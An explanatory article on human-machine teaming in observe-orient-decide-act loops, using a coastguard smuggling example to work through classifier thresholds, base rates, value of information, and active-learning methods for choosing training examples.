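# Human-machine teaming in observe-orient-decide-act loops: who should select the data and who should trust the classifier

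## What is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, and what does a classifier do in it?

The observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, is a model of how people and organisations make decisions against an opponent. They observe their surroundings, orient themselves (work out what the observations mean), decide what to do, and act, then observe again to see what the action changed. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon, developed the idea from the 1970s onwards. Western armed forces adopted it, followed by business consultants, sports coaches and trial lawyers.

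Software now does part of the work in many such cycles. An analyst who once went through every radar track may now look first at those picked out by a classifier, a program that assigns items such as images, documents or vessels to categories. Engineers call this human-machine teaming, in which people and software depend on each other's work to complete a shared task. The team's performance depends a good deal on which data enter the cycle and what the person does with the classifier's answer.

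### Where the loop came from

Boyd wrote in the early 1980s that the loop came from "work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests of YF-16/17". He made the note in the margin of a critic's paper, and Brown and Osinga (2025) reproduce it in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of his recorded lectures. He rejected the popular account, which traces the loop to the dogfights of the Korean War, in which he flew F-86 Sabres. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, still gives that account.

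The YF-16 and YF-17 were prototype fighters that competed for an Air Force contract in the early 1970s. Boyd had earlier helped create a mathematical model that compared aircraft by how quickly they could gain and lose energy, and its diagrams predicted a close contest. The YF-16 won easily. Boyd attributed this to its transition rate, the speed at which it could switch from one manoeuvre to another. In a 1975 briefing he extended the finding to war in general. He argued that a side that changes faster than its adversary can follow looks unpredictable and confuses that adversary. Brown and Osinga relate that Boyd's experience as a pilot also shaped his thinking, and that he had studied why American aircraft beat the MiG-15 in Korea. But the puzzle that led to the loop was the YF-16's unexpectedly easy win, some twenty years after that war.

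Boyd spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s and was still describing a straight sequence of four steps as late as 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, on the website Slightly East of New. His slides from the 1980s, however, already showed orientation influencing the other three steps. In early 1995 he mailed a pencil draft of the loop to an associate who was to turn it into a computer graphic. According to the associate's account in *Influence strategies*, on the same website, the two mostly discussed which arrows inside the orientation box should be solid or dashed and which way they should point. The finished diagram went into a five-slide briefing dated 28 June 1995. Boyd never drew the circle of four boxes that most people know, which is a simplification made by others.

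### The four steps

Suppose an analyst on a coastguard watch floor is looking for smugglers among the vessels that pass through a strait.

Observation takes in more than sensor data. Boyd's final diagram of the loop, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, lists outside information, unfolding circumstances, and feedback from the observer's earlier decisions and actions as inputs to this step. For the analyst, that means radar tracks, ships' broadcast positions, a tip from a port official, and the news that the last boarding party found only fish.

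In the orient step, people interpret what they have observed. Boyd included five linked elements in this step: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", meaning taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces into a new picture. A trawler that loiters at night without broadcasting its position looks like poor seamanship to someone who grew up around the fishing fleet, but the same behavior looks like a rendezvous to someone who has spent three years on smuggling cases.

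The diagram also labels "decision" as "hypothesis" and "action" as "test". The analyst decides that the trawler is worth boarding, which amounts to a guess about what is in the hold. The boarding tests that guess, and the result becomes a new observation that starts the loop again.

Boyd's diagram also has two arrows that the familiar circle leaves out. Both are marked "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation, and skip the usual order. One runs back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look and what they notice. The other runs forward to action, bypassing decision. Brown and Osinga explain these links as intuitive responses built up over a lifetime of going through the cycle, or through long work with the same people. Boyd's own examples were sports teams and families. Similarly, an experienced watch officer who sees two vessels closing on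 each other reaches for the radio without first making a deliberate decision.

This is why Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the point of main effort. Orientation is also where the loop can go wrong without anybody noticing. An analyst who expects smugglers to come from the south at night will assign the radar time there. Some smugglers turn up, as they would in most closely watched places, and the analyst becomes more confident. No observations from the north contradict the expectation, because nobody is looking there. The feedback in the diagram can correct a belief only if someone collects the observations that would count against it.

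An organisation also runs several loops at once. Boyd held that each level of command has its own cycle, slower at higher levels, and that the faster cycles should work within the rhythm of the slower ones. On the coast, the analyst can turn a camera in seconds, while headquarters may decide once a month which stretches of water the patrol aircraft cover. Much of what the analyst can observe therefore depends on how headquarters has oriented itself.

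The loop is good enough to show where a piece of software fits in, though critics find it too simple or too focused on speed.

### What a classifier does

Engineers train a classifier to recognise smugglers from past cases labelled with the right answer, instead of writing rules for it. They adjust the classifier until its output matches those labels as closely as they can get it, then run it on new cases.

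*AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for American defence and intelligence users, illustrates the process with a collection of one million video clips, each about three seconds long. Each clip has one of roughly 380 labels, such as "barking" or "clapping", based on what a human observer believed was happening in it. Some labels are ambiguous, such as "cramming", which can mean studying the night before an exam or forcing things into a box. The classifier ranks the possible labels for a new clip by probability. In a 2018 competition, the winning programs ranked the correct label first about 30% of the time and in the top five about 60% of the time. Those figures are old, but classifiers still produce graded scores, and someone has to choose what to do with them.

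For the vessels, the training examples would be records of past boardings and what the inspectors found. The classifier gives each new vessel a score between 0 and 1, higher for vessels that resemble the smugglers in those records. Somebody sets a threshold, say 0.6, and the system flags every vessel that scores above it.

The classifier's hit rate is the share of smugglers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest vessels it flags. A lower threshold adds flags and removes none, so more smugglers get caught and more honest skippers get boarded. A higher threshold does the reverse. For a given classifier, moving the threshold cannot improve both rates at once. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about which mistake is worse, and that judgement cannot be derived from the training examples.

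A third number, the base rate, is the share of all vessels that are smuggling. It doesn't depend on the classifier or on evidence about any particular vessel. People tend to leave it out when they judge how far to believe a flag, and the arithmetic below shows how that misleads them.

Finally, a classifier's score can't always be read as a probability. A classifier has calibrated confidence if about 70% of the vessels it scores at 70% turn out to be smugglers, and likewise at every other score. Calibration is useful, but if one vessel in ten smuggles, a program that scores every vessel at 10% is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone choose which one to board. Calibration can also lapse as traffic changes. Scores that matched last year's frequencies will be too high this year if half the smugglers have moved to another coast.

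In Boyd's terms, the classifier does part of the orienting. It takes observations (a track, a speed, a gap in the position broadcasts) and gives them a label, such as "probable smuggler". Its training examples play the role of previous experience in Boyd's diagram. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* gives military decision-support software a similar role, citing the TITAN ground systems, which gather and display battlefield data, as an aid to observing and orienting. The label is only one input to the decision to board, which also depends on how many patrol boats are free, the weather, the consequences of a wrongful boarding, and what the analyst knows that isn't in the database.

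Designers can, however, let the classifier's output control more of the loop. A flag could turn the camera toward the flagged vessel, controlling observation, or send out a patrol boat, controlling action. Boyd's implicit arrows follow the same two routes, but they start from a person's habits instead of a program.

How far the wiring goes is what people have in mind when they talk about a human's place relative to the loop:

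- *In the loop*: the system takes no action until a person approves it.
- *On the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- *Out of the loop*: the system acts, and no person takes part.

The terms are best known from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch defines an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under a human operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that does so without any human input. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compares these terms with the Pentagon's directive of the time, in which "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch treats some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because the human supervision is so limited.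 An analyst with four seconds to veto each boarding would be in much the same position.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that keeping a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected a gradual move to human oversight. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and remove them step by step as confidence in the system grew. National law prevented this in a defence-surveillance case because it requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, however good the technology becomes.

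### The analyst's numbers

Now give the strait some figures. One vessel in ten is smuggling, so the base rate is 10%. The classifier has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both sound respectable. Out of 1,000 vessels, this is what happens:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest vessels | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

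The classifier flags 80 of the 100 smugglers and 90 of the 900 honest vessels, which makes 170 flags, or 17% of the traffic. In probabilities:

P(flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17

The chance that a flagged vessel is a smuggler follows from Bayes' rule, which divides the correct flags by all the flags:

P(smuggler | flag) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

So a flag is right 47% of the time. The classifier is eight times as likely to flag a smuggler as an honest vessel, but honest vessels outnumber smugglers nine to one, so slightly more than half of the flags fall on honest vessels. In a strait where one vessel in a hundred smuggles, the same classifier with the same two rates would be right in only about 7% of its flags.

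The flag is still useful, because it raises the analyst's chance of picking a smuggler from 10% to 47%. Only about 2.4% of unflagged vessels are smugglers (20 in 830), but those 20 are a fifth of all the smugglers in the strait. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the classifier labels 890 of the 1,000 vessels correctly, or 89%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

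These figures assume that the system sees every vessel in the strait and that someone then has to deal with 170 flags. They leave open who decides which vessels the analyst and the classifier look at, and with which sensors. They also leave open when the analyst should act on a flag that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

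## What is the difference between data-to-decisions and decisions-to-data?

Who picks the vessels for the analyst and the classifier depends on where the work starts. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, describe two starting points and place both in an OODA loop. Data-to-decisions starts from the data at hand, which machines process into results that people use to decide. Decisions-to-data starts from a choice somebody has to make and looks for the data that could change it.

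Blasch and colleagues think that people now take results from the machine and then decide and act, but would rather "select data in concert with the machine decision boundaries". For the strait's classifier, that boundary is the threshold of 0.6. A minute of camera time might move a vessel that scores 0.58 over the threshold, while a vessel that scores 0.05 will probably stay unflagged whatever the camera shows. An analyst who can see the scores knows where another look is most likely to change the classifier's answer, and may also have information about the 0.05 vessel that the classifier lacks. Blasch and colleagues conclude that people and machines should share the selection of data as well as the decision.

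They make this case in a single paragraph, and most of the paper is about holding machine output to the analytic standards of American intelligence agencies. The idea is plausible, but their only support for it is the example of a user's query for text recognition. They ran no experiment and cite no survey of what users prefer.

Testing it would be hard. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, reports that controlled experiments on whether AI helps analysts were less useful than hoped. Few military staff are free to take part, and nobody knows what would have happened if the analysts had chosen differently.

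### Two terms with one abbreviation

Defense Secretary Robert Gates named data-to-decisions one of seven research priorities in a memorandum of 19 April 2011 that also ordered a roadmap for each, according to Burt (2011), in *Gates Approves Seven S&T Priorities, Roadmaps For POM Planning*. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Lemnios (2012), told a House subcommittee that funding for data-to-decisions would go to automated analysis, text analytics and user interfaces. The aim was to cut the time and staff needed to go through large data sets.

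In *Data to Decisions Advanced Technology* (2012), a budget request from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Defense Department admitted that its sensors collected so much more data than its technology could handle that it threw most of it away. It also counted more than 388 references to decision-support programmes in its research database. For 2013, the office requested about $27.5 million for its part of the work, which was meant to fill gaps between the armed services' own projects. The Pentagon's total science and technology request that year was $11.9 billion.

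Schwartz (2011), in *Data-to-Decisions S&T Priority Initiative*, laid out the technical plan for the Office of Naval Research. Sensors were covering more ground in finer detail while the number of trained analysts stayed flat or fell, so Schwartz wanted tools that would let each analyst manage 100 times as many moving tracks. Small volumes of data with urgent deadlines would go to automatic systems, very large volumes with long deadlines would go to "discovery", and people with machine assistance would handle the cases in between. Schwartz insisted that the human should not be "a servant to the architecture". The plan for seven to ten years ahead included interfaces that would estimate a user's beliefs and intentions and fetch relevant data unasked, so the machine would select data according to its guess of what the user needed.

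Three years later, the National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014), a committee review requested by the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, called data-to-decisions "an umbrella term that is not clearly defined". The committee found that more information alone does not produce better decisions, especially when team members want different things or when delays obscure which action had which effect. It also doubted that the OODA loop suits complex decisions, because four steps in sequence don't readily show feedback or several options branching out at once. The criticism about feedback applies more to the popular circular version of the loop than to Boyd's own diagram, which has many feedback paths.

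Less has been written about decisions-to-data, and much of it traces back to one researcher. Blasch (2014), in *Decisions-to-Data using Level 5 information fusion*, used the term for systems that combine data from many sources and rely on users to refine the result, on the grounds that complete automation was not achievable. Blasch (2015), in *One decade of the Data Fusion Information Group (DFIG) model*, made the analyst responsible for writing the queries that a system uses to find and process stored data. Confusingly, both Blasch's term and the Pentagon's, data-to-decisions, are abbreviated D2D.

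### Starting from the data

In data-to-decisions, the work starts when data arrives. Suppose the coastguard's radar sweeps the whole strait day and night. Software collects the returns and fuses them with the ships' broadcast positions, giving each vessel one track. It then aggregates the tracks into a picture of the strait that people can search and display. *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications* (2025) divides the path from sensor to screen into the same four stages: collection, fusion, aggregation and usage. The classifier scores each track, and the analyst receives a list of flagged tracks.

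The machine filters the data, though people shaped the filter months earlier when they placed the radar, labelled the training examples and set the threshold. The analyst on shift sees 170 of 1,000 vessels flagged and has no particular reason to open the other 830 tracks.

This workflow fails most visibly through overload. If the radar's reach doubles and the traffic is similar everywhere, 170 flags become 340, but the coastguard has no more boats than before. Better automation helps less than it might seem to, because somebody still has to find its mistakes. Schwartz set a target of more than 98% for joining fragments of a track correctly, and the roadmap rose from fewer than ten tracks an hour to 1,000. If each track needs only one such join, a 2% error rate means one mistake every five hours at ten tracks an hour, but twenty mistakes an hour at 1,000.

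Irrelevant output is harder to notice because each result may be correct. In the introduction to the 2014 report, the National Academies point out that sensors measure what they can, which is seldom what the decision maker most needs to know. Radar gives a vessel's position and speed, but the analyst wants to know what is in the hold. A correct flag is also useless if the vessel has already left the coastguard's waters.

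### Starting from the decision

Suppose the coastguard has one patrol boat and must send it to the north or south channel by midnight. In decisions-to-data, the analyst starts from that choice. The analyst writes down the two options and asks what fact would decide between them, perhaps the number of unlit boats in the north channel since dusk. Then the analyst looks for a source that could provide the number before midnight, turns a camera north, reads the count and sends the boat.

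In decisions-to-data, the person who frames the question does the filtering before the camera records anything. The analyst sees a few answers to one question instead of a long list of flags.

The name is newer, but intelligence agencies have long described their work in roughly this way. Jamieson (2024), in *Human Machine Teaming*, divides the standard intelligence cycle into five functions: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis, and dissemination. Sensors start collecting only after somebody states what they need to know. Jamieson, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, complains that the functions have become separate departments that pass work from one to the next. The delay can make an answer useless, for example if it arrives after a boat has already left.

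Speed can be fixed, at least in principle, but the narrowness of the search is a deeper problem, as it was for the analyst who watched only the south. The camera counts only unlit boats in the north channel, so it misses the smugglers crossing on the lit evening ferry, and the low count looks like success.

Starting with a question does not guarantee a manageable amount of data. US Army intelligence analysts follow a workflow that begins with tasking, the instruction to collect something in particular, yet *Sensor overload* (Pellicano and Duff, 2018) describes them as facing an avalanche of raw data. A requirement such as "watch this road" identifies the road but gives little indication of which of the next 10,000 passing cars matters. Tying the requirement to a decision narrows the data further. *Data Analytics in the Combatant Command*, published in The Strategy Bridge, applies the same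 idea to data already in storage, recommending that a commander's decisions be used to ration scarce analysis time.

The two workflows often meet in one operation. *Conversational Sensing* (2014), a paper on software agents that gather reports from people and sensors, gives a military example that begins with an eyewitness report, so the data come first. But the patrols and sensors were in place because a mission commander had earlier stated requirements. The episode counts as data-to-decisions if the account starts with the eyewitness report, or decisions-to-data if it starts with the commander's requirements. The distinction is more useful for describing a single choice, such as where to point the camera next, than a whole organisation.

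### Collecting first and asking later

Some American intelligence officers have argued for going much further in starting from data. Their method, activity-based intelligence, collects records of what people and vehicles do, from as many sources as possible, and searches them for patterns. The US Air Force used it to develop targets in the campaign against Islamic State, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021). *Activity Based Intelligence Revolutionizing Military Intelligence Analysis*, an article in an American military journal, gives it four principles:

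- *Georeference to discover*: each record gets a place and a time, if possible at the moment of collection.
- *Integrate before exploitation*: analysts combine sources before they study any one of them in depth.
- *Data neutrality*: no source outranks another by default, so a video on social media may matter as much as a radar image.
- *Sequence neutrality*: an old record may matter as much as a new one, because a later clue can give it a meaning that nobody saw at the time.

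The article contrasts this with collection against preset targets, which suited the Cold War. Soviet bombers and missile crews followed doctrine, so analysts knew what preparations looked like and could send sensors to watch for them. Insurgents and small networks leave fainter, briefer traces. Analysts using activity-based intelligence may therefore answer questions that nobody has asked, and collection managers don't need to know in advance how analysts will use the data.

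Its main example is the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. The White House later said that American agencies had collected signs of preparation during the three days before. The article describes a hypothetical analyst who looks at satellite images of the area and sees nothing unusual. After receiving an intercepted tip that someone has ordered a chemical attack, the analyst looks again and recognises the preparations. The scenario was written with hindsight, when it was already known which tip was true and which place mattered. Analysts at the time would also have had all the other tips.

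The method has a clear advantage on the strait. If the coastguard archives every track for two months and an informant then names a trawler, the analyst can trace where the trawler went and which vessels it met. A coastguard that recorded only the southern approaches would have no northern tracks to check. The National Research Council committee saw the same incentive to keep more data, because a record's relevance depends on a task that may not exist yet.

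This approach involves a great deal of data. The article describes drone video growing from a spot 0.1 kilometres on a side to planned systems that cover 30 by 30 kilometres, which is 90,000 times the area. It proposes that analysts stop working through about 80% of what comes in and concentrate on the pertinent 20%. But a record can only be pertinent to a particular question. A pattern-finding program can detect that a trawler's route is unusual, but only someone with a decision in mind can judge whether that matters. The method's advocates partly accept this, because their scheme uses the patterns to direct the next round of collection.

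### What a piece of data is worth

Starting from the decision has one clear advantage, which is that it allows a price to be put on data. *The Value of Information in War* credits the method to Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor who published it in 1966. The value of information is the reduction in expected loss from seeing a piece of data before deciding:

VOI = minₐ E[L(a)] − Eₓ[ minₐ E[L(a) | x] ]

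Here *a* is an action, L(a) is its loss, *x* is what the data show, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the loss from the best action available now. For the second term, the analyst finds the best action for each result the data might show, then averages the losses from those actions, weighted by the probability of each result.

In the strait example, one vessel in ten smuggles. Suppose a missed smuggler costs 100, an inspection costs 20 whatever the inspectors find, and inspectors always find contraband if it is there. If *p* is the chance that a vessel is smuggling, letting it go costs 100 × *p* on average, so inspecting it costs less when *p* is above 20%.

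Without the classifier, letting a vessel go results in an average loss of 10 and inspecting it results in a loss of 20, so the analyst's best policy is to let every vessel through.

The classifier flags 17% of vessels, and 47% of those are smugglers. Letting a flagged vessel go would cost 47 on average, so the analyst inspects it for 20. Among the 83% without a flag, 2.4% are smugglers, and letting one of these go costs only 2.4. Altogether:

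Expected loss with the classifier = (0.17 × 20) + (0.83 × 2.4) ≈ 3.4 + 2.0 = 5.4

VOI = 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 per vessel

In this example, missing a smuggler is five times as bad as carrying out an inspection, so the analyst should act on a flag even when it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the value of information. With an informant who was never wrong, the coastguard would inspect only the smugglers, at an average cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2 per vessel, so the informant would be worth 8. This figure is the expected value of perfect information, which Gross, in *Techniques for Engineering Decisions*, teaches as the most that a decision maker should pay any expert. The classifier is worth a little over half as much.

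The coastguard could add a second sensor that goes off for 50% of smugglers and 40% of honest vessels. It carries some information, because smugglers set it off more often. The table shows how much it changes the analyst's estimate, assuming its errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

| | Chance of a smuggler if the sensor goes off | Chance of a smuggler if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor used alone | 12% | 8% |
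| Vessel already flagged by the classifier | 53% | 43% |
| Vessel not flagged by the classifier | 3% | 2% |

No row crosses 20%. The analyst who relies on the sensor alone lets every vessel go, and the analyst who also has the classifier inspects exactly the vessels the classifier flagged. The sensor never changes the decision, so it is worth nothing, even if it is free, although an engineer who judged it by whether it improved the estimates would install it. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), a chapter of the same committee's report, gives the general rule that gathering information is a waste if the choice would be the same whatever the information showed.

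The sensor could still be useful elsewhere. In a strait where 18% of vessels smuggle and there is no classifier, an alarm raises the chance that a vessel is smuggling to 21.5%, just enough to justify an inspection, and the sensor is worth about 0.6 per vessel. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before. It is valuable here because the chance of smuggling was already close to the level that justifies an inspection, which a specification sheet can't show.

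### When the numbers are missing

The calculation needs a list of options, a cost for each outcome and a probability for each state of the world. The National Research Council committee concedes that the costs and probabilities are often hard to establish, and the result can be sensitive to them. If a missed smuggler costs 40 instead of 100, inspection is worthwhile only when the probability of smuggling is above 50%. A flag that is right 47% of the time then no longer justifies an inspection, and the classifier's value drops from 4.6 to zero. The value also drops to zero if the cost stays at 100 but only one vessel in a hundred is smuggling, because a flag is then right only about 7% of the time.

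Decision analysts answer with sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see when the choice changes. On the strait, with the original base rate, the flag changes what the analyst does as long as a missed smuggler costs between about 43 and 830. Below that range the analyst would inspect nothing, and above it everything, regardless of the flag. So the coastguard only needs to be fairly sure that the harm a smuggler does is between about two and forty times the cost of an inspection, which people can debate sensibly without an exact figure.

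That works because the strait problem is what Dstl calls a puzzle, meaning that more information leads to an answer someone can check, in this case by opening the hold. Dstl distinguishes puzzles from mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Nobody can check the answer to a mystery when the decision is made, and analysts may not know which evidence is relevant. They can still assign probabilities, but a sensitivity analysis will only vary the possibilities they thought to include.

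The problem is worse when the threat is unknown. Suppose smugglers begin to use small submarines, which nobody at the coastguard has imagined. The analyst's model leaves out submarines, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never moves a probability off zero. The calculated value of underwater microphones that could only detect submarines would then be zero, for the same formal reason as for the sensor that goes off for 40% of honest vessels. But a coastguard that had recorded underwater sound for no particular reason might notice an engine where the radar showed no ship. This is the best argument for collecting some data that no current decision needs, though the coastguard can't use Howard's formula to decide how much to spend on it.

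## Who should choose the examples a classifier learns from?

The strait's classifier learned from records of past boardings, so the officers who chose which vessels to board also chose its examples. If they mostly boarded trawlers, the classifier had few yachts to learn from. Adding examples costs money because someone has to label each one, whether by boarding a vessel or by having a lawyer read a legal document.

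### Four ways to choose

Suppose the coastguard has a large pool of unlabelled tracks and can afford 2,000 labels. It could choose the tracks in four ways:

- *Random sampling*: a program draws 2,000 tracks by lot, people label them all, and engineers train the classifier on the result.
- *Uncertainty sampling*: engineers train a first classifier on a few labelled tracks and use it to score the rest. People label the batch with scores closest to even odds, engineers retrain the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.
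- *Top-ranked sampling*: the cycle is the same, but people label the tracks with the highest scores.
- *Guided search*: people look for smugglers themselves, using case files, keywords or their knowledge of the trade, and add what they find to the training set.

Uncertainty sampling and top-ranked sampling are both forms of active learning, in which a classifier's scores determine what people label next. A common version of uncertainty sampling, set out by Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, picks the item with the highest entropy:

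x* = argmaxₓ [ − Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x) log P(yⱼ | x) ]

Here *x* is an unlabelled item, the yⱼ are the possible labels, and P(yⱼ | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to each label. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99, so people label the vessels that score near 0.5. Blasch and colleagues similarly suggested selecting data near the classifier's decision boundary. But a second look at a vessel helps with one boarding decision, while a new label can change the score of every later vessel.

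### Why rare categories are hard

If one vessel in 1,000 is smuggling, a random sample of 2,000 vessels will contain two smugglers on average, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none. Finding 30 smugglers would require labeling about 30,000 randomly chosen vessels.

Uncertainty sampling also works poorly at first. A classifier trained on two smugglers can recognise little beyond those two, and the vessels it scores near 0.5 are mostly legitimate ones that look a bit odd. If both known smugglers were trawlers, a smuggling yacht may score close to zero. Nobody labels the yacht because of its low score, so the next classifier scores yachts just as low.

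Someone who knows the trade might find ten smugglers in old case files in an afternoon. This helps so much because the first example is usually the hardest to find. If 1,000 vessels are listed in order of length and all the smugglers fall in one short run, the coastguard might need hundreds of boardings to find one by chance. Once it has one, it can find each end of the run in about ten boardings by repeatedly halving the remaining gap. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, showed that adding search to labelling can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed on some problems.

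However, people searching for examples mostly find the kinds of examples they already know to look for. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) describes a researcher collecting news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles that use the phrase lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. The researcher couldn't easily notice this bias, because they wouldn't see the articles the search missed.

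### Searching for pages that advertisers avoid

Attenberg and Provost compared search with active learning in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), which appeared at a conference as *Why label when you can search?* (2010). They were working for a company that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages. In their six text collections, between one item in 20 and one in 200 belonged to the category sought. They measured how often a classifier scored a random relevant item above a random irrelevant one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

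Guided search performed far better than the other methods. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it reached the high nineties with far fewer examples. Uncertainty sampling improved quickly, then stalled for a long stretch. Attenberg and Provost tracked how the classifier ranked the relevant posts during the stall and found groups whose ranks barely changed, because nobody was labelling similar posts. In another collection, they removed relevant pages until only one page in 10,000 was relevant. Random and uncertainty sampling then could not reliably find even one relevant page after 10,000 labels.

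Search usually costs more per example, so the experiments also varied its cost. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling were about equally good value when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In the company's experience, finding several hundred objectionable pages cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. At the eight-to-one ratio, it was much cheaper to start with search and switch to uncertainty sampling once the gains tailed off than to use either method throughout.

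However, Attenberg and Provost only simulated search, by drawing equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items at random from a pool that was already labeled. Their simulated searcher therefore found each kind of relevant page in proportion to how common it was, which the contraception example suggests a real searcher would not do. They acknowledged this, and noted that real searchers might also do better than the simulation if they found especially informative pages first. The experiment is good evidence that having enough relevant examples matters more than having ambiguous ones, but much weaker evidence about how well people search.

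### Reviewing documents for lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that the other side has properly asked for, which can mean finding a few thousand among a million emails. When lawyers use a classifier to find them, they call it *technology-assisted review*. *Recall* is their term for the hit rate, the share of the requested documents that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged documents that were in fact requested.

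*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three procedures on eight review tasks, four of them from real legal matters. A simulated reviewer gave each document the same label an earlier human reviewer had given it, including any mistakes.

In continuous active learning, the reviewer labelled 1,000 documents found by a keyword search. The program then repeatedly trained a classifier on the labelled documents and gave the reviewer the 1,000 top-scoring documents that remained to label. Simple active learning began with the same 1,000 documents but chose later ones by uncertainty sampling, then stopped training and gave the reviewer a final ranked list. The third procedure trained on random documents before producing its list. The table shows how many thousand documents the reviewer had to read, including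 those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

| Share of documents that are relevant | Continuous (top-ranked) | Simple (uncertainty) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training did worse than the other methods on every task, and the gap was widest where relevant documents were rarest. Uncertainty sampling's results were close to those of top-ranked sampling, but they were calculated as if training had stopped at the best possible moment, which Cormack and Grossman could identify only afterwards. On the task where 0.36% of documents were relevant, stopping after 2,000 training documents instead of the ideal number raised the total from 12,000 to 210,000. Continuous active learning has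 no separate training phase, so nobody has to decide when to stop training, although lawyers must still decide when to end the review.

Starting with a keyword search also reduced the number of documents needed. On the task with the rarest relevant documents, a random starting batch of 1,000 contained only two relevant ones. Continuous active learning then needed 637,000 of the collection's roughly 724,000 documents, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, later cut the starting input to a short query or a single relevant document. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) suggested that active learning may be best for starting a review and less suited to the whole of it.

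Some lawyers had argued for training on random samples because a keyword search might leave out whole classes of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples can miss classes too. In their example, 1% of a million emails and 1% of 100,000 spreadsheets are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include, on average, ten relevant emails but only one relevant spreadsheet, and more than a third of such samples would include no relevant spreadsheets. A classifier trained on a sample with none might treat every spreadsheet as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman also found it hard to imagine that a bias from the keyword search would survive many rounds of continuous active learning.

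### When the starting examples miss a kind

Silcock and Löwe tested whether such a bias persists, using other selection methods. They started each classifier with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant texts, used each method to select 1,000 more, and repeated every comparison 25 times. About 1% of the texts in each pool were relevant. In one task the classifier had to find hate speech against any religious group, but all 50 relevant starting texts were about Muslims.

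The classifier trained by uncertainty sampling found only 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning, which trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones and picks the texts least like those already labelled. The second task was to find news stories about world events or sport, starting from examples that included no sport. Every active method found 86% to 91% of the sport stories. Silcock and Löwe think the difference between the tasks may lie in how well the classifier can separate the category from other texts. A few labelled sport stories were enough for it to recognise others, whereas even with the best methods, more than four in five of the texts flagged as hate speech were flagged wrongly.

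This weakens the case for uncertainty sampling after a keyword search. It doesn't settle the dispute over continuous active learning, because Silcock and Löwe did not test top-ranked sampling.

The advantage of picking unfamiliar items disappeared in image search. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, started with one relevant and five irrelevant images and labelled ten more in each of 25 rounds. They divided each category into clusters of similar images and counted the clusters each method reached. On one collection, uncertainty sampling reached 90% of the clusters, random sampling 11% and discriminative active learning 10%. With so few labels, the images least like the labelled ones were almost all irrelevant. The classifier also separated categories much better than the hate-speech classifier did, so its scores were more useful for choosing which images to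 label.

Zaher and colleagues found that top-ranked sampling did better on small categories and uncertainty sampling on large ones, where the top-ranked images tend to be near-duplicates. Users seldom know the size in advance, so they combined the two rules. For a classifier score f(x), people label items in order of:

- 1 − |0.5 − f(x)|, if f(x) is at least 0.5
- f(x), if f(x) is below 0.5

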